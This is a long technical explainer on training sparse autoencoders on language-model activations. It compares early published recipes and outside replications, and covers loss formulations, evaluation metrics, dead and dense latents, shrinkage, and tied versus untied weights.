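# Training details behind sparse autoencoder results: what early papers left out and what later work showed to matter

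## How a sparse autoencoder is trained and how training fails

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a language model. It reconstructs each activation from a few active hidden units, and researchers hope that each unit will represent something a person can name. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how neural networks compute their outputs. Much of the later work builds on the version in *Towards Monosemanticity*, which Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic published in October 2023. Results depend heavily on the training settings, but early papers omitted many of these, put them in an appendix, or stated them without an ablation test, which compares runs that differ only in that setting.

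### Activations and the case for a sparse decomposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the standard design, each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token on its own. Both blocks add their output to the token's running vector, called the residual stream. The vector at any of these places in a layer is called an activation, and the place is called the site. An SAE works on one layer and one site at a time, usually the residual stream, the MLP output or the attention output.

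Neurons, the single entries of an activation, are poor units to interpret. Bricken and colleagues describe one neuron in a small transformer that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in activation space. Those directions must overlap, but the overlap causes little interference as long as few concepts are present on any one token.

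If the hypothesis holds, a good decomposition needs more directions than the activation has entries, and it should use only a few of them at a time. With more directions than entries, infinitely many combinations add up to the same vector. Sparsity makes the problem solvable by giving a reason to prefer one of them.

Bricken and colleagues applied this to a 512-neuron MLP, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 hidden units. One hidden unit responded to Arabic script. Arabic text made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the unit was active, and no single MLP neuron behaved like it. Many papers call such a unit a feature. Calling it a "latent" is safer, because "feature" can then refer only to the concept the unit may represent. The number of latents is the SAE's width.

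### Encoder, decoder and loss

For an activation x, the SAE computes a list of latent activations f and then a reconstruction x̂:

f = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each row of the encoder matrix W_enc belongs to one latent. The product of that row with the centred input, plus the latent's bias, gives a pre-activation, and the ReLU function replaces it with zero if it is negative. Each column of W_dec is a decoder vector, the direction that a latent adds to the reconstruction in proportion to its activation. Training lowers the following loss, averaged over many activations:

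L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a coefficient λ times the L1 norm of the latent activations, which equals their sum because none is negative. The L1 norm stands in for the number of active latents, the quantity the penalty is meant to limit, because a count has no useful gradient, as Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) note in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. However, halving every latent activation and doubling every decoder vector would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction or the number of active latents. The 2023 recipe prevents this by holding every decoder vector at length one.

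A small example shows one pass. Take x = (1.2, 1.6) and three latents with decoder vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Let the encoder rows equal the decoder vectors, let b_dec be zero, and let the encoder biases be −1.5, −2 and −0.5. The pre-activations are:

- latent 1: 1.2 − 1.5 = −0.3
- latent 2: 1.6 − 2 = −0.4
- latent 3: (0.6 × 1.2) + (0.8 × 1.6) − 0.5 = 1.5

After the ReLU, f = (0, 0, 1.5). The decoder returns 1.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.9, 1.2), which differs from the input by (0.3, 0.4), a squared error of 0.25. With λ = 1, the penalty is 1.5 and the loss is 1.75. The L1 term favours this single latent, whose decoder vector points in the same direction as x, over latents 1 and 2 together. Those two could reconstruct x exactly with activations of 1.2 and 1.6, but the penalty, and so the loss, would be 2.8.

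Papers also differ in how they compute the squared error. Rajamanoharan and colleagues sum it over the entries of the vector, while Bricken and colleagues average it but sum the L1 term. A remark below Bricken and colleagues' formula specifies this, but the formula itself does not. For a 512-entry activation, averaging the error gives the L1 term 512 times more weight relative to reconstruction at the same λ.

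### Measuring the result

*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) names two figures by which most work judges an SAE. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token; in the example above it is 1. Loss recovered concerns the language model. The evaluator replaces the real activations with SAE output, lets the model predict text, and measures its cross-entropy loss, which is lower when the predictions are better. The score sets the damage against a baseline, usually the loss after replacing the activations with zeros:

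loss recovered = 1 − (loss with SAE − normal loss) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

The score depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose the normal loss is 3.3 and the SAE raises it to 3.6. If zeroing the activations raises it to 10, the SAE has recovered about 96%; if zeroing raises it only to 5, the same SAE scores 82%. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI point out in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) that zeroing the residual stream damages a model so badly that even poor SAEs score well. Their largest SAE, with 16 million latents, scored 98.2% by this measure on GPT-4, yet with that SAE in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. Bricken and colleagues also thought their own percentages were too high.

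Normalized error is measured on the activations. It is the squared error divided by the squared error from always guessing the mean activation. If the mean were zero in the worked example, that guess would have an error of 4, and the normalized error would be 0.25/4, or 6.25%. Some papers report "variance explained", which is roughly one minus the normalized error.

An SAE can explain more of the variance than another and still raise the model's loss more. Bloom (2024), in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, released one SAE per layer for a small OpenAI model whose normal loss is 3.3. The layer 9 SAE explained 92.05% of the variance and raised the loss to 3.45. The layer 11 SAE explained more, 93.30%, but raised the loss to 3.57.

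None of these metrics measures interpretability either. An infinitely wide SAE could hold a decoder vector for every possible activation and use one latent per token. As Gao and colleagues observe, it would reconstruct perfectly at the lowest possible L0 but reveal no structure. Less extreme cases occur in practice. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) found SAEs with similar cross-entropy scores that differed markedly on tests of how cleanly latents separate concepts. In *SAEBench* (2025), a suite of such tests, one family of SAEs did far better at separating concepts despite slightly worse reconstruction.

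Scoring interpretability directly can also mislead. Bricken and colleagues had Anthropic's model Claude write an explanation of each latent and then predict the latent's activations from the explanation. Latents from a transformer with randomized weights got a higher median score than latents from the real one, because many of them fired on a single token and were trivial to describe, though human scoring favoured the real model. The same team had also looked for a single metric to guide their work. They tried the total information in the SAE and the data, but it did not generally track how interpretable the latents seemed.

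Sparse autoencoder results are hard to check because nobody has a list of a language model's true features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) therefore audits six of the SAEBench tests on a synthetic model built from about 16,000 known features.

### Dead latents

Because no score is conclusive, trainers also look at how often each latent fires. A latent's density is the fraction of tokens on which it is active, and a histogram of densities on a logarithmic scale shows problems that don't appear in averages. Bloom describes a healthy histogram as having most of its mass between about one token in 100,000 and one in 1,000. Problems show up as latents that fire much less or much more often than this.

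Dead latents, at the low end, have not activated over a long stretch of data. The length of that stretch is a matter of convention. Gao and colleagues use 10 million tokens, while Bricken and colleagues looked back over 12,500 training steps, or about 102 million activations at their batch size of 8,192. The same latent could therefore be dead by the first definition but not the second.

Dead latents stay dead because of the ReLU. Training adjusts each weight in proportion to its gradient, which measures how a tiny change in the weight would affect the loss. In the worked example, latent 1 has a pre-activation of −0.3. A slight change to its encoder weights might move this to −0.29 or −0.31, but the ReLU outputs zero either way. The loss doesn't change, so the gradient for the latent's encoder row and bias is exactly zero. The gradient for its decoder vector is also zero because it is proportional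 to the latent's activation. The L1 penalty has no effect on an activation that is already zero.

A latent that doesn't fire on one token can still learn from others on which it does. But a latent whose pre-activation is negative on every token in the data receives no gradient from any of them. The only parameter affecting it that still changes is the shared bias b_dec, which shifts the inputs of all latents and might happen to make it fire again.

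In a test on GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died when they did nothing to prevent it. They also cite an Anthropic SAE in which 12 million of the 34 million latents were alive. Dead latents waste computation and leave the SAE with less capacity than its stated width. Bricken and colleagues associated them with a learning rate that is too high, a batch that is too small, repetitive data, too many training steps and the choice of optimizer. They based this list on experience, without controlled comparisons to support it.

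A count of dead latents can also understate the problem. The same team found a cluster of latents that fired on roughly one token in ten million. Almost none of these were interpretable, while almost all latents in the more frequently firing cluster were. More of the rare latents died with longer training, and the team considered the cluster an artefact of training.

### Dense latents

Dense latents, at the other end of the histogram, fire on a large share of tokens. Bloom sets the threshold at one token in 100 or one in 10, and reports that these latents help reconstruction immensely but generally seem uninterpretable. Weakening the sparsity penalty leaves fewer latents dead but produces more dense ones, and Bloom writes that avoiding both had felt like "a bit of an art form".

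Researchers disagree about whether dense latents are a failure. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, count a latent as dense if it activates on more than one token in 10. They trained an SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and erased the directions spanned by its dense latents from the activations. A new SAE trained on what remained had almost no dense latents. When they instead erased the directions spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, the new SAE learned dense latents again. The result held at two SAE widths, and longer training did not reduce the number of dense latents. Some dense latents tracked a token's position in the sentence or the text, information a model plausibly needs on every token.

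The control makes this good evidence that dense latents respond to something in the activations, but it doesn't rule out that some are training artifacts. Gao and colleagues found that SAEs for GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 entries, tended to learn many dense latents when 256 latents could be active per token, and more clearly at 512. Those dense latents were noticeably less interpretable.

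The two teams also differ on why dense latents often come in pairs with nearly opposite decoder vectors. Gao and colleagues guessed that the second latent cancels spurious activations of the first, a symptom of failed optimization. Sun and colleagues interpret the pair as covering the two opposite directions of one line. That interpretation fits the arithmetic. A ReLU latent can add its decoder vector but not subtract it, so a direction that a model uses with both signs takes two latents.

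### Shrinkage

A latent can fire on the right tokens but with the wrong strength. Suppose one latent should reconstruct the value 2, with λ = 1. If its activation is a, the loss is (2 − a)² + a. A perfect reconstruction, a = 2, gives a loss of 2. Lowering a to 1.5 adds 0.25 of error but reduces the penalty by 0.5, so the loss falls to 1.75. Lowering it further to 1 brings the loss back to 2. The derivative, 2a − 3, is zero at a = 1.5, so that is the optimum, and further training won't change it. In the three-latent example above, the third latent was already at this optimum, with an activation of 1.5, although 2 would have reconstructed the input exactly.

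This bias towards small activations is called shrinkage or feature suppression. In general, a feature of true strength g comes out as g − λ/2 (Wright and Sharkey, 2024, *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*), so every active latent loses the same amount, and a feature weaker than λ/2 disappears. If the loss averages the squared error over d entries, each active latent loses λd/2 instead, which is about 0.5 with Wright and Sharkey's settings (λ = 0.002 and d = 512). In the SAEs they trained on Pythia-70m, a small open model, the reconstructions averaged less than 90% of the length of the originals at every layer but the last.

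The formula leaves out how often a feature occurs. But when Wright and Sharkey retrained the decoder without the penalty, the correction to each latent correlated with how often it activated as well as how strongly, so the one-latent account is incomplete.

Gao and colleagues used a more direct test, freezing the decoder and the set of active latents and then searching for the activation values that minimized reconstruction error. The values rose on average in SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, but not in those trained without one. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) repeated the test and found that the correction raised activations by nearly a quarter and closed 91% of the L1 autoencoder's reconstruction gap. The L1 penalty's bias toward low activations affects any ranking of latents by strength and any alarm set at a given activation.

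### The choices a trainer makes

Someone who sets out to train an SAE first picks a layer, a site and a width. The equations leave the rest open:

- Initialization: the encoder rows can start as copies of the decoder vectors or as independent random numbers. The bias b_dec can start at zero, at the mean of the data or at its geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to a sample of activations.
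- Scale of the data: the SAE can take activations as they come or after rescaling, which also changes what a given λ does. Gao and colleagues centre every activation and give it length one.
- The L1 coefficient λ: Wright and Sharkey used 0.002, Bloom 0.00008 at all twelve layers. Gao and colleagues tried five values between 0.0017 and 0.017 for their L1 baseline.
- Learning rate: the size of each update was 0.001 for Wright and Sharkey and 0.0004 for Bloom.
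- Schedule: the learning rate can stay constant, climb from a low value at the start (warm-up) or fall towards the end (decay). The trainer also sets the length of the run and the size of each batch. Bloom trained on 300 million tokens and Bricken and colleagues on 8 billion activations; batches ranged from 64 for Wright and Sharkey to 131,072 for Gao and colleagues.
- Treatment of dead latents: the trainer can leave them alone, re-initialize them during the run (resampling), or add a loss term that sends them a gradient.

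## October 2023: the first published recipes and their gaps

In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic described how they made most of these choices, largely in an appendix of training advice. Their appendix is the most detailed of the early recipes. It explains many of the choices but contains few measurements of their effects.

### The Anthropic recipe

The team first trained a one-layer transformer language model on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of text. They ran it on 40 million passages from the Pile and recorded the MLP activations after the ReLU for 250 tokens from each passage. They shuffled the resulting 10 billion activation vectors so that every batch would mix many passages. They then trained the SAE for 1 million steps on batches of 8,192 vectors, about 8.2 billion in all, without using any vector twice. Bricken and colleagues consider the lack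 of repetition important and write that more data made the latents subjectively "sharper", but they give no figures for either claim.

The encoder and decoder have separate weights, which start from PyTorch's default random initialization. The bias b_dec starts at the geometric median of the data. The team added this bias after experiments on toy data with a constant offset, where the SAE did not behave as expected without it. The appendix gives no reason for starting at the median and does not compare it with starting at the mean or zero. The team may have chosen the median because a few extreme activations would shift it less than the mean.

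The optimizer is Adam, a form of gradient descent that sets a separate step size for each weight based on that weight's recent gradients. The appendix doesn't give the learning rate, but it says the team tried several rates and run lengths. Lower rates gave a lower loss and more latents in the interpretable density cluster, provided the run was long enough. Lowering the rate during the run brought no further gain. The appendix also omits Adam's other settings and doesn't say whether the team rescaled the activations. One outside group that followed the recipe reports in *Some open source dictionaries and dictionary learning* that it had to add a short warm-up because too many latents were dying in the first few steps with Adam.

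Bricken and colleagues write that theory and ablation tests support their changes to a standard autoencoder, but that they "do not provide rigorous ablation experiments" because the changes came at different stages of the project and can interact. They offer intuition and anecdotal evidence instead. They also rank the changes roughly by importance, with the bias first, then the separate encoder weights, resampling, the learning rate, and a correction to Adam's gradients. A reader can use the ranking to decide where to start, but not to work out how much each change contributed or whether it still helps once the others are in place.

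### Why decoder vectors have length one

The limit on decoder vector length closes the loophole noted earlier. The three-latent example shows how much an SAE could gain without that limit. The third latent fires at 1.5 and its decoder vector is (0.6, 0.8), so it adds (0.9, 1.2) to the reconstruction. Dividing the latent's encoder row and bias by 10 and multiplying its decoder vector by 10 lowers the activation to 0.15 and changes the decoder vector to (6, 8). Their product is still (0.9, 1.2), so the squared error stays at 0.25. But the penalty falls from 1.5 to 0.15, which lowers the loss from 1.75 to 0.40 without improving the reconstruction.

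Without a limit on the length of the decoder vectors, the optimizer could keep lengthening them and shrinking the activations to match. Scaling every decoder vector by a factor c in this way has the same effect as replacing the penalty coefficient λ with λ/c. As c grows, the penalty approaches zero and stops encouraging the autoencoder to use few latents. Anthropic kept the limit until April 2024.

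The team first enforced this constraint by rescaling every decoder vector to length one after each Adam step. The same example shows how this can go wrong. The decoder vector (0.6, 0.8) already points in the direction of the input, and the reconstruction falls short by (0.3, 0.4) only because the penalty has shrunk the activation. The gradient for the decoder vector is −2 × 1.5 × (0.3, 0.4) = (−0.9, −1.2), so a step against this gradient would lengthen the vector without changing its direction.

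Plain gradient descent would lengthen the vector, and rescaling would return it to where it was. Adam divides each entry's gradient by the typical size of that entry's recent gradients, so on the first step both entries move by the same amount. With a learning rate of 0.1, chosen large to make the effect visible, the vector moves from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.7, 0.9), and rescaling turns that into (0.614, 0.789), so a vector that was already right has rotated. Adam's running averages also include the gradient component that lengthens the vector, although rescaling undoes the lengthening every time. This inflates Adam's estimate of the typical gradient size and shrinks the useful part of later steps.

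The remedy is to remove the part of the gradient that points along the decoder vector d before Adam uses it:

g′ = g − (g · d) d

In the example, g · d = −1.5, so g′ = (0, 0) and the vector does not change. Rescaling is still necessary because even a step at right angles to a vector lengthens it slightly. Bricken and colleagues report "a small but real reduction in total loss" from this projection but do not say how large the reduction was.

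### Resampling, step by step

Dead latents receive no gradient, so the recipe replaces their weights by hand. The procedure has six steps:

1. At training steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, find every latent that has not fired in the previous 12,500 steps. That window is half the interval between rounds, so a latent revived in one round has 12,500 steps to settle before its activity counts towards the next.
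2. Compute the loss on a random sample of 819,200 inputs, or 100 batches' worth, to find out where the SAE does badly.
3. Give each input a chance of selection proportional to the square of its loss. An input with three times the loss of another has nine times the chance, so new latents go mostly to the worst cases. Because the choice is random, they don't all go to the same few.
4. For each dead latent, draw one input, scale it to length one, and make it the new decoder vector. The latent then points at something the SAE currently reconstructs poorly.
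5. Use the same direction for the encoder row, with 0.2 times the average length of the living latents' encoder rows, and set the encoder bias to zero. The latent can now fire on inputs like the chosen one, which gives it a gradient again, but it fires weakly and so disturbs the rest of the network little. Bricken and colleagues call this resetting of length and bias crucial.
6. Reset Adam's running averages for every weight and bias that changed.

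The appendix doesn't explain the last step, resetting Adam's averages. The reason is probably that the old averages come from the replaced latent and would distort the first updates to the new one. But with Adam's usual settings, 12,500 steps without a gradient reduce the average of squared gradients to about four millionths of its earlier value, so the reset may be little more than a precaution.

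The team reports that resampling increased the number of latents in the interpretable cluster and lowered the total loss. It did better than leaving dead latents alone or giving them fresh random weights. These are the right comparisons, but the appendix has no numbers for either. The team suggests that resampling may work by giving the network more chances to find a promising direction. They also admit that each round still caused sudden spikes in the loss and that resampling too often made training diverge.

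All four rounds fall within the first tenth of the run, so a latent that dies in the remaining 900,000 steps stays dead. Outside researchers soon tested the procedure. Templeton, Batson and Henighan returned to the problem of latents dying in very wide SAEs in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024).

### Two related recipes

A month before Anthropic published its recipe, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) described a similar method in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Both teams followed an idea that Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge had tried in 2022 at Conjecture, an AI safety company, and written up in *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. Sharkey later supervised the work by Cunningham and colleagues.

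The 2022 report mainly concerns toy data, for which the true directions are known. Sharkey and his co-authors generated 256-dimensional vectors from 512 random directions, with about five active at a time, and tested whether an SAE would find those directions. They measured the cosine similarity between each true direction and its closest decoder vector, then averaged over all the true directions. With 512 latents, L1 coefficients from about 0.03 to 0.3 worked well, and SAEs up to eight times wider still recovered almost all the directions. The main text gives the training settings: Adam with a learning rate of 0.001, batches of 256, and a decoder initialized with orthogonal vectors.

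Results on a real language model were weaker. On the MLP activations of a 31-million-parameter transformer, SAEs of different widths learned mostly different directions, and their average similarity never exceeded about 0.4. In a later retrospective, Sharkey called these results underwhelming and strongly suspected that the SAEs were undertrained. Conjecture had not released its proprietary code, so outside researchers rebuilt the toy experiment and shared their version in *[Replication] Conjecture’s Sparse Coding in Toy Models*.

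Cunningham and colleagues trained their SAEs on activations from two open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, mostly from the residual stream. They used Adam with a learning rate of 0.001 on 5 to 50 million activation vectors, and each run took less than an hour on one GPU. Anthropic's runs used at least 160 times as many distinct vectors. According to the appendix, training lasted one to three epochs, or passes over the data, and larger SAEs took longer to converge. But the SAEs in the paper's main interpretability comparison trained for ten epochs, according to that chart's caption. The paper doesn't give the batch size or the initialization.

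Days after Anthropic's publication, one of Cunningham's co-authors listed the differences between the two recipes in *Comparing Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning to Ours* (2023). One concerns the bias. Anthropic's SAE subtracts b_dec from the input and adds it to the output, while the SAE of Cunningham and colleagues has only an encoder bias. The subtraction makes no difference to what the encoder can compute, because

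W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc = W_enc x + (b_enc − W_enc b_dec)

and an ordinary encoder bias could learn the bracketed term. The addition at the output does matter. Without it, an SAE has to use latents to represent whatever is constant in the data.

Comparing the quality of the results can't show which recipe is better. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the layer 2 residual stream of Pythia-70M with SAE output, the model's perplexity (the exponential of its cross-entropy loss) rose from 25 to 40, a substantial loss increase of 0.47. But Anthropic trained its SAEs on a different site in a different model, with far more data, and any of those differences could affect the results more than the choice of bias.

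### Tied and untied weights

The recipes disagree most sharply on whether to tie the encoder and decoder weights. Cunningham and colleagues tie them, so each latent's encoder row is the same vector as its decoder vector. They expect the direction that detects a feature to be the same as, or very similar to, the direction that represents it. Tying also halves the memory the SAE needs and removes any doubt about which of the two vectors to interpret. Anthropic and Conjecture use separate encoder and decoder weights.

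An untied encoder can separate features with similar decoder vectors better than a tied one. Suppose two latents have decoder vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and the input is (1, 0). A tied encoder gives the first latent a pre-activation of 1 and the second 0.8, although only the first feature is present. A bias could suppress the second response, but it would also weaken that latent when its own feature occurs. An untied encoder can instead use the rows (1, −1.33) and (0, 1.67), so that each latent gives 1 on its own direction and 0 on the other's.

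Bricken and colleagues saw this pattern in their trained SAEs. Latents with similar decoder vectors, such as several that respond to different kinds of base64 text (a way of writing data as letters and digits), had encoder rows that leaned away from each other. Neel Nanda, an outside researcher whose replication they published alongside the paper, found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a latent's encoder row and its decoder vector. He concluded that the two serve different functions and should not be tied. In the calculation above, the similarity is 0.6 even though both latents work perfectly, so a low value does not necessarily indicate a problem.

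Still, both observations show only that training separates the two vectors when it is free to, not that the resulting latents are better. Aidan Ewart, a co-author of the Cunningham paper, commented below *Comparing Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning to Ours* that untied weights could reduce noise between features that overlap in direction but never occur together. He also warned that more expressive autoencoders might not stay interpretable. The post's author wanted to use an interpretability score to settle the question, but considered the existing scores too coarse.

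He also had a practical argument for tying. Researchers often test a latent by subtracting its contribution from the model's activation. If a tied latent with direction X fires at 5, subtracting 5X and running the encoder again brings it to zero, and the reconstruction loses the same 5X. If the encoder reads along X but the decoder writes along Y, the same subtraction changes the input by 5X and the reconstruction by 5Y, which makes the test harder to interpret.

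Only Cunningham and colleagues directly compared tied and separate encoder and decoder matrices. They found that tying did no harm on the residual stream, but on MLP activations it reduced performance somewhat and left fewer latents alive. They give no figures. Since Anthropic worked on MLP activations, the two teams' choices conflict less than they appear to.

Tying also affects how much the length limit matters. Cunningham and colleagues normalize their vectors for the reason given above, but in a tied SAE, making a decoder vector ten times longer also makes its encoder row ten times longer, which raises the activation. A more negative bias can offset this for an input of one particular strength, but not across a range of strengths. The loophole is therefore much narrower than in the other two recipes, and Cunningham and colleagues report no test of whether the limit was still necessary.

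### The same coefficient, three different penalties

All three teams varied the L1 coefficient, which makes it the best-tested setting of the period. But their values are not comparable, because each team wrote the loss differently. Take an activation with n entries and an SAE with m latents, and call the published coefficient α. Conjecture averages the squared error over the n entries and the penalty over the m latents. Cunningham and colleagues print a formula that sums both, while Anthropic, as noted earlier, averages the error and sums the penalty. Converted to the summed form used in this chapter's first equations, the effective coefficient is:

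- Conjecture: λ = αn/m
- Cunningham and colleagues: λ = α
- Bricken and colleagues: λ = αn

For n = 512, m = 4,096 and α = 0.001, these come to 0.000125, 0.001 and 0.512. The same published α would therefore give a penalty 4,096 times stronger in Anthropic's recipe than in Conjecture's.

Dividing by m caused another problem. Sharkey had wanted to keep the penalty per latent roughly constant as SAEs grew, but with the division, doubling the width halved the penalty's weight on every activation. The 2022 report found that wider SAEs needed larger coefficients and concluded that trainers must search over width and coefficient together. At least part of that dependence comes from the division. Sharkey later called the choice "pretty silly" and wrote that it had made good settings harder to find. He credited Logan Smith with noticing the problem during the work on the Cunningham paper.

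Cunningham and colleagues chose a sparsity coefficient of 0.00086 for the residual stream and 0.00032 for MLP activations, after plotting how many latents stayed active at different coefficients and widths. As they raised the coefficient, sparsity improved and reconstruction worsened smoothly, with no bend in the curve to suggest a best value. They took this as some evidence that no single decomposition is the correct one. Anthropic's team trained at several coefficients and judged the results by L0, the language model's loss and the density histograms, without a rule for choosing a coefficient.

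### Dead latents without resampling

Neither of the earlier recipes addresses dead latents, but both contain evidence on when they appear. On the residual stream, Cunningham and colleagues could make an SAE at least four times wider than the activation before latents began to die. On MLP activations, many latents died even with the L1 coefficient at zero. In an SAE with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half might be active enough to interpret, leaving fewer usable latents than neurons. The problem was less severe in early layers.

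Latents died even at a coefficient of zero, so the penalty cannot be the only cause. Cunningham and colleagues attribute the deaths to the MLP's nonlinearity, which leaves a large part of the input space empty, so a latent can easily get stuck where there is almost no data. They planned to re-initialize dead latents in future work. Anthropic had chosen the MLP, the harder site, so it almost certainly needed some remedy.

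Conjecture, by contrast, had found no dead latents when training on the real model's MLP activations, even with 102,400 latents. On toy data, latents had died when the penalty was too strong or the SAE too wide, so the team had proposed using the first deaths as a sign that the settings were about right. The team considered the lack of deaths on the real model very tentative evidence that it might hold more than 100,000 features. Sharkey later regretted publishing that figure because readers took it too seriously.

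Undertraining is a more likely explanation for Conjecture's result than a lenient definition of death. The team had collected only about 15 million vectors per layer, and latents that have barely moved from their starting point have had little chance to die. Conjecture's definition of death was also stricter than Anthropic's. Conjecture checked for firings over 3,000 batches of 256, or 768,000 activations, so a latent that fires on one token in 5 million would usually count as dead. That latent would also fail the standard of Cunningham and colleagues, who counted a latent as active only if it fired more than ten times in 10 million activations. It would count as alive under Anthropic's definition, because it would fire about 20 times in the window of 102 million activations.

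### Where each choice appears

The table lists where each choice appears and the evidence for it. "Reported" means that the team describes a test's outcome without giving numbers or plots, and "shown" means that it publishes them.

| Choice | Conjecture | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder weights | Untied; main text; no test | Tied; main text; test reported | Untied; appendix; no direct comparison |
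| Decoder length of one | Main text; no test | Main text; no test | Main text and appendix; test of gradient projection reported |
| Output bias | None; main text; no test | None; main text; no test | Main text and appendix; toy test reported |
| Dead latents | Counted, not treated; main text | Counted, not treated; appendix | Resampled; main text and appendix; test reported |
| L1 coefficient | Main text; test shown | Main text and appendix; test shown | Appendix; test shown |
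| Learning rate | 0.001; main text; no test | 0.001; appendix; no test | Test reported; value not in the appendix |
| Batch size | 256; main text; no test | Absent | 8,192; appendix; no test |
| Initial weights | Orthogonal decoder; main text; no test | Absent | PyTorch default; appendix; no test |
| Rescaling of activations | Absent | Absent | Not in the appendix |

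## Late 2023: outside reproductions test the first recipe

Three write-ups from late 2023 describe outside attempts to follow Anthropic's recipe on publicly available models. Nanda (2023), in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, checked whether the main results held. Marks and Mueller (2023), in *Some open-source dictionaries and dictionary learning infrastructure*, released SAEs for a six-layer model and their training code. Conmy (2023), in *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs*, ranked five training choices by how much they seemed to matter.

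| | Nanda | Marks and Mueller | Conmy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | gelu-1l, one layer | Pythia-70m, six layers | gelu-1l, one layer |
| Width | 16,384 | 8,192 and 32,768 | Mainly 65K and 131K |
| Training tokens | 2 billion | About 800 million | About 245 million in most runs |
| Revival of dead latents | Fresh random weights | Anthropic's procedure | A close version of Anthropic's procedure |
| Learning-rate warmup | None mentioned | At the start | At the start and after each resampling |

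### Nanda's replication

The gelu-1l model has 2,048 MLP neurons, which use GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU. Nanda's SAE had eight latents per neuron, the same ratio as Anthropic's main SAE, and took about 12 hours to train on one GPU. It recovered 92% of the loss relative to zeroing the MLP. Replacing every activation with the mean scores 25% on that scale, so the SAE recovered about 89% relative to the mean.

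Nanda concluded that the core results replicated. He set aside a large group of latents that almost never fired, and six of the first eight he examined from the rest seemed interpretable. One responded to a connective followed by a pronoun, as in "and I", and made the model more likely to predict "'ll" next. He says he did not study this rigorously, and eight latents are a small sample.

Nanda departed from the recipe in several ways. Bricken and colleagues revive a dead latent by pointing it at an input that the SAE reconstructs badly, but Nanda gave it new random weights, which he called the lazy route. He also reset latents that still fired, but on fewer than one token in 100,000, and repeated the procedure every 120 million tokens. He notes that this stops the SAE from learning features that really are that rare.

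The third departure was a bug. Nanda removed the part of each gradient that points along the decoder vector, but forgot to rescale the vectors to length one afterwards, so their lengths drifted. This partly reopened the loophole in the L1 penalty, and Nanda warns that it may have affected his other results. Excluding rarely firing latents, he found a median cosine similarity of 0.5 between a latent's encoder row and its decoder vector. The bug is less likely to have affected this figure, because cosine similarity does not depend on the vectors' lengths. The distribution also had a smaller peak near 0.75, which he could not explain.

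### Most latents almost never fired

Nanda found no completely dead latents, but about 60% fired on fewer than one token in 10,000 and formed a separate peak in the density histogram. None of those he looked at were interpretable, and removing them all lowered loss recovered only from 92% to 91%. In Anthropic's main SAE, 4% of latents were dead and 7% were in the ultralow-density cluster.

The two percentages may not measure quite the same thing. In Bricken and colleagues' example histogram, even the interpretable latents cluster around one token in 100,000, so Nanda's cut-off would count many of them as rare. But a difference in definition can hardly explain the whole gap, because his rare latents formed a distinct peak.

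Nanda suspected that his simpler resampling caused the ultralow-density latents. A later reproduction by the GitHub user shehper (2024), in the repository *sparse-dictionary-learning*, fits that guess. It used Anthropic's full resampling procedure on a new one-layer model and an SAE of 4,096 latents. In that run, 93% of the latents were alive, and only 5% of those had ultralow density. However, the run also differed from Nanda's in its model, text, learning rate and length, so the result can't be attributed to resampling alone. The model or the site may matter too. When Nanda applied his same settings to the MLP output of a two-layer model, he got dead latents but few ultralow-density ones.

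The rare latents had nearly identical encoder directions, and 97.5% of their encoder rows had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the cluster's average. On one input, 95% of these latents fired together. But their decoder vectors had almost no similarity to one another. A second SAE, trained from a different random seed, produced a cluster with nearly the same encoder direction, at a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the first.

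Nanda suspected that the direction was a real property of the transformer because different seeds agreed on it. He looked for a meaning in the texts that activated it most and in the words it promoted, but found none. He then trained an SAE whose weights had to stay at right angles to the direction. That SAE formed a new cluster of rarely active features around a different direction.

A commenter on Nanda's post proposed that these latents were slowly dying. Training changes a latent only when it fires, so one that fires very rarely takes a long time to die. If some encoder direction stops a latent from firing on nearly all the data, every useless latent should drift towards it, and blocking that direction would make them all drift towards the next best one. The commenter also predicted that such latents would fire less and less often. But in Nanda's run, the rare latents began to fire more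 often after about 1.6 billion tokens. Their firing rates rose above his threshold for re-initializing them and kept rising. By the end, most fired on between one in 30,000 and one in 10,000 tokens.

### Anthropic's explanation of the shared direction

In February 2024, Templeton, Batson and Henighan at Anthropic traced the direction to a small number of MLP neurons that are only weakly active across the dataset. The rare latents put almost all their encoder weight on these neurons. Ordinary latents put similar weight on these neurons but also high weight on others.

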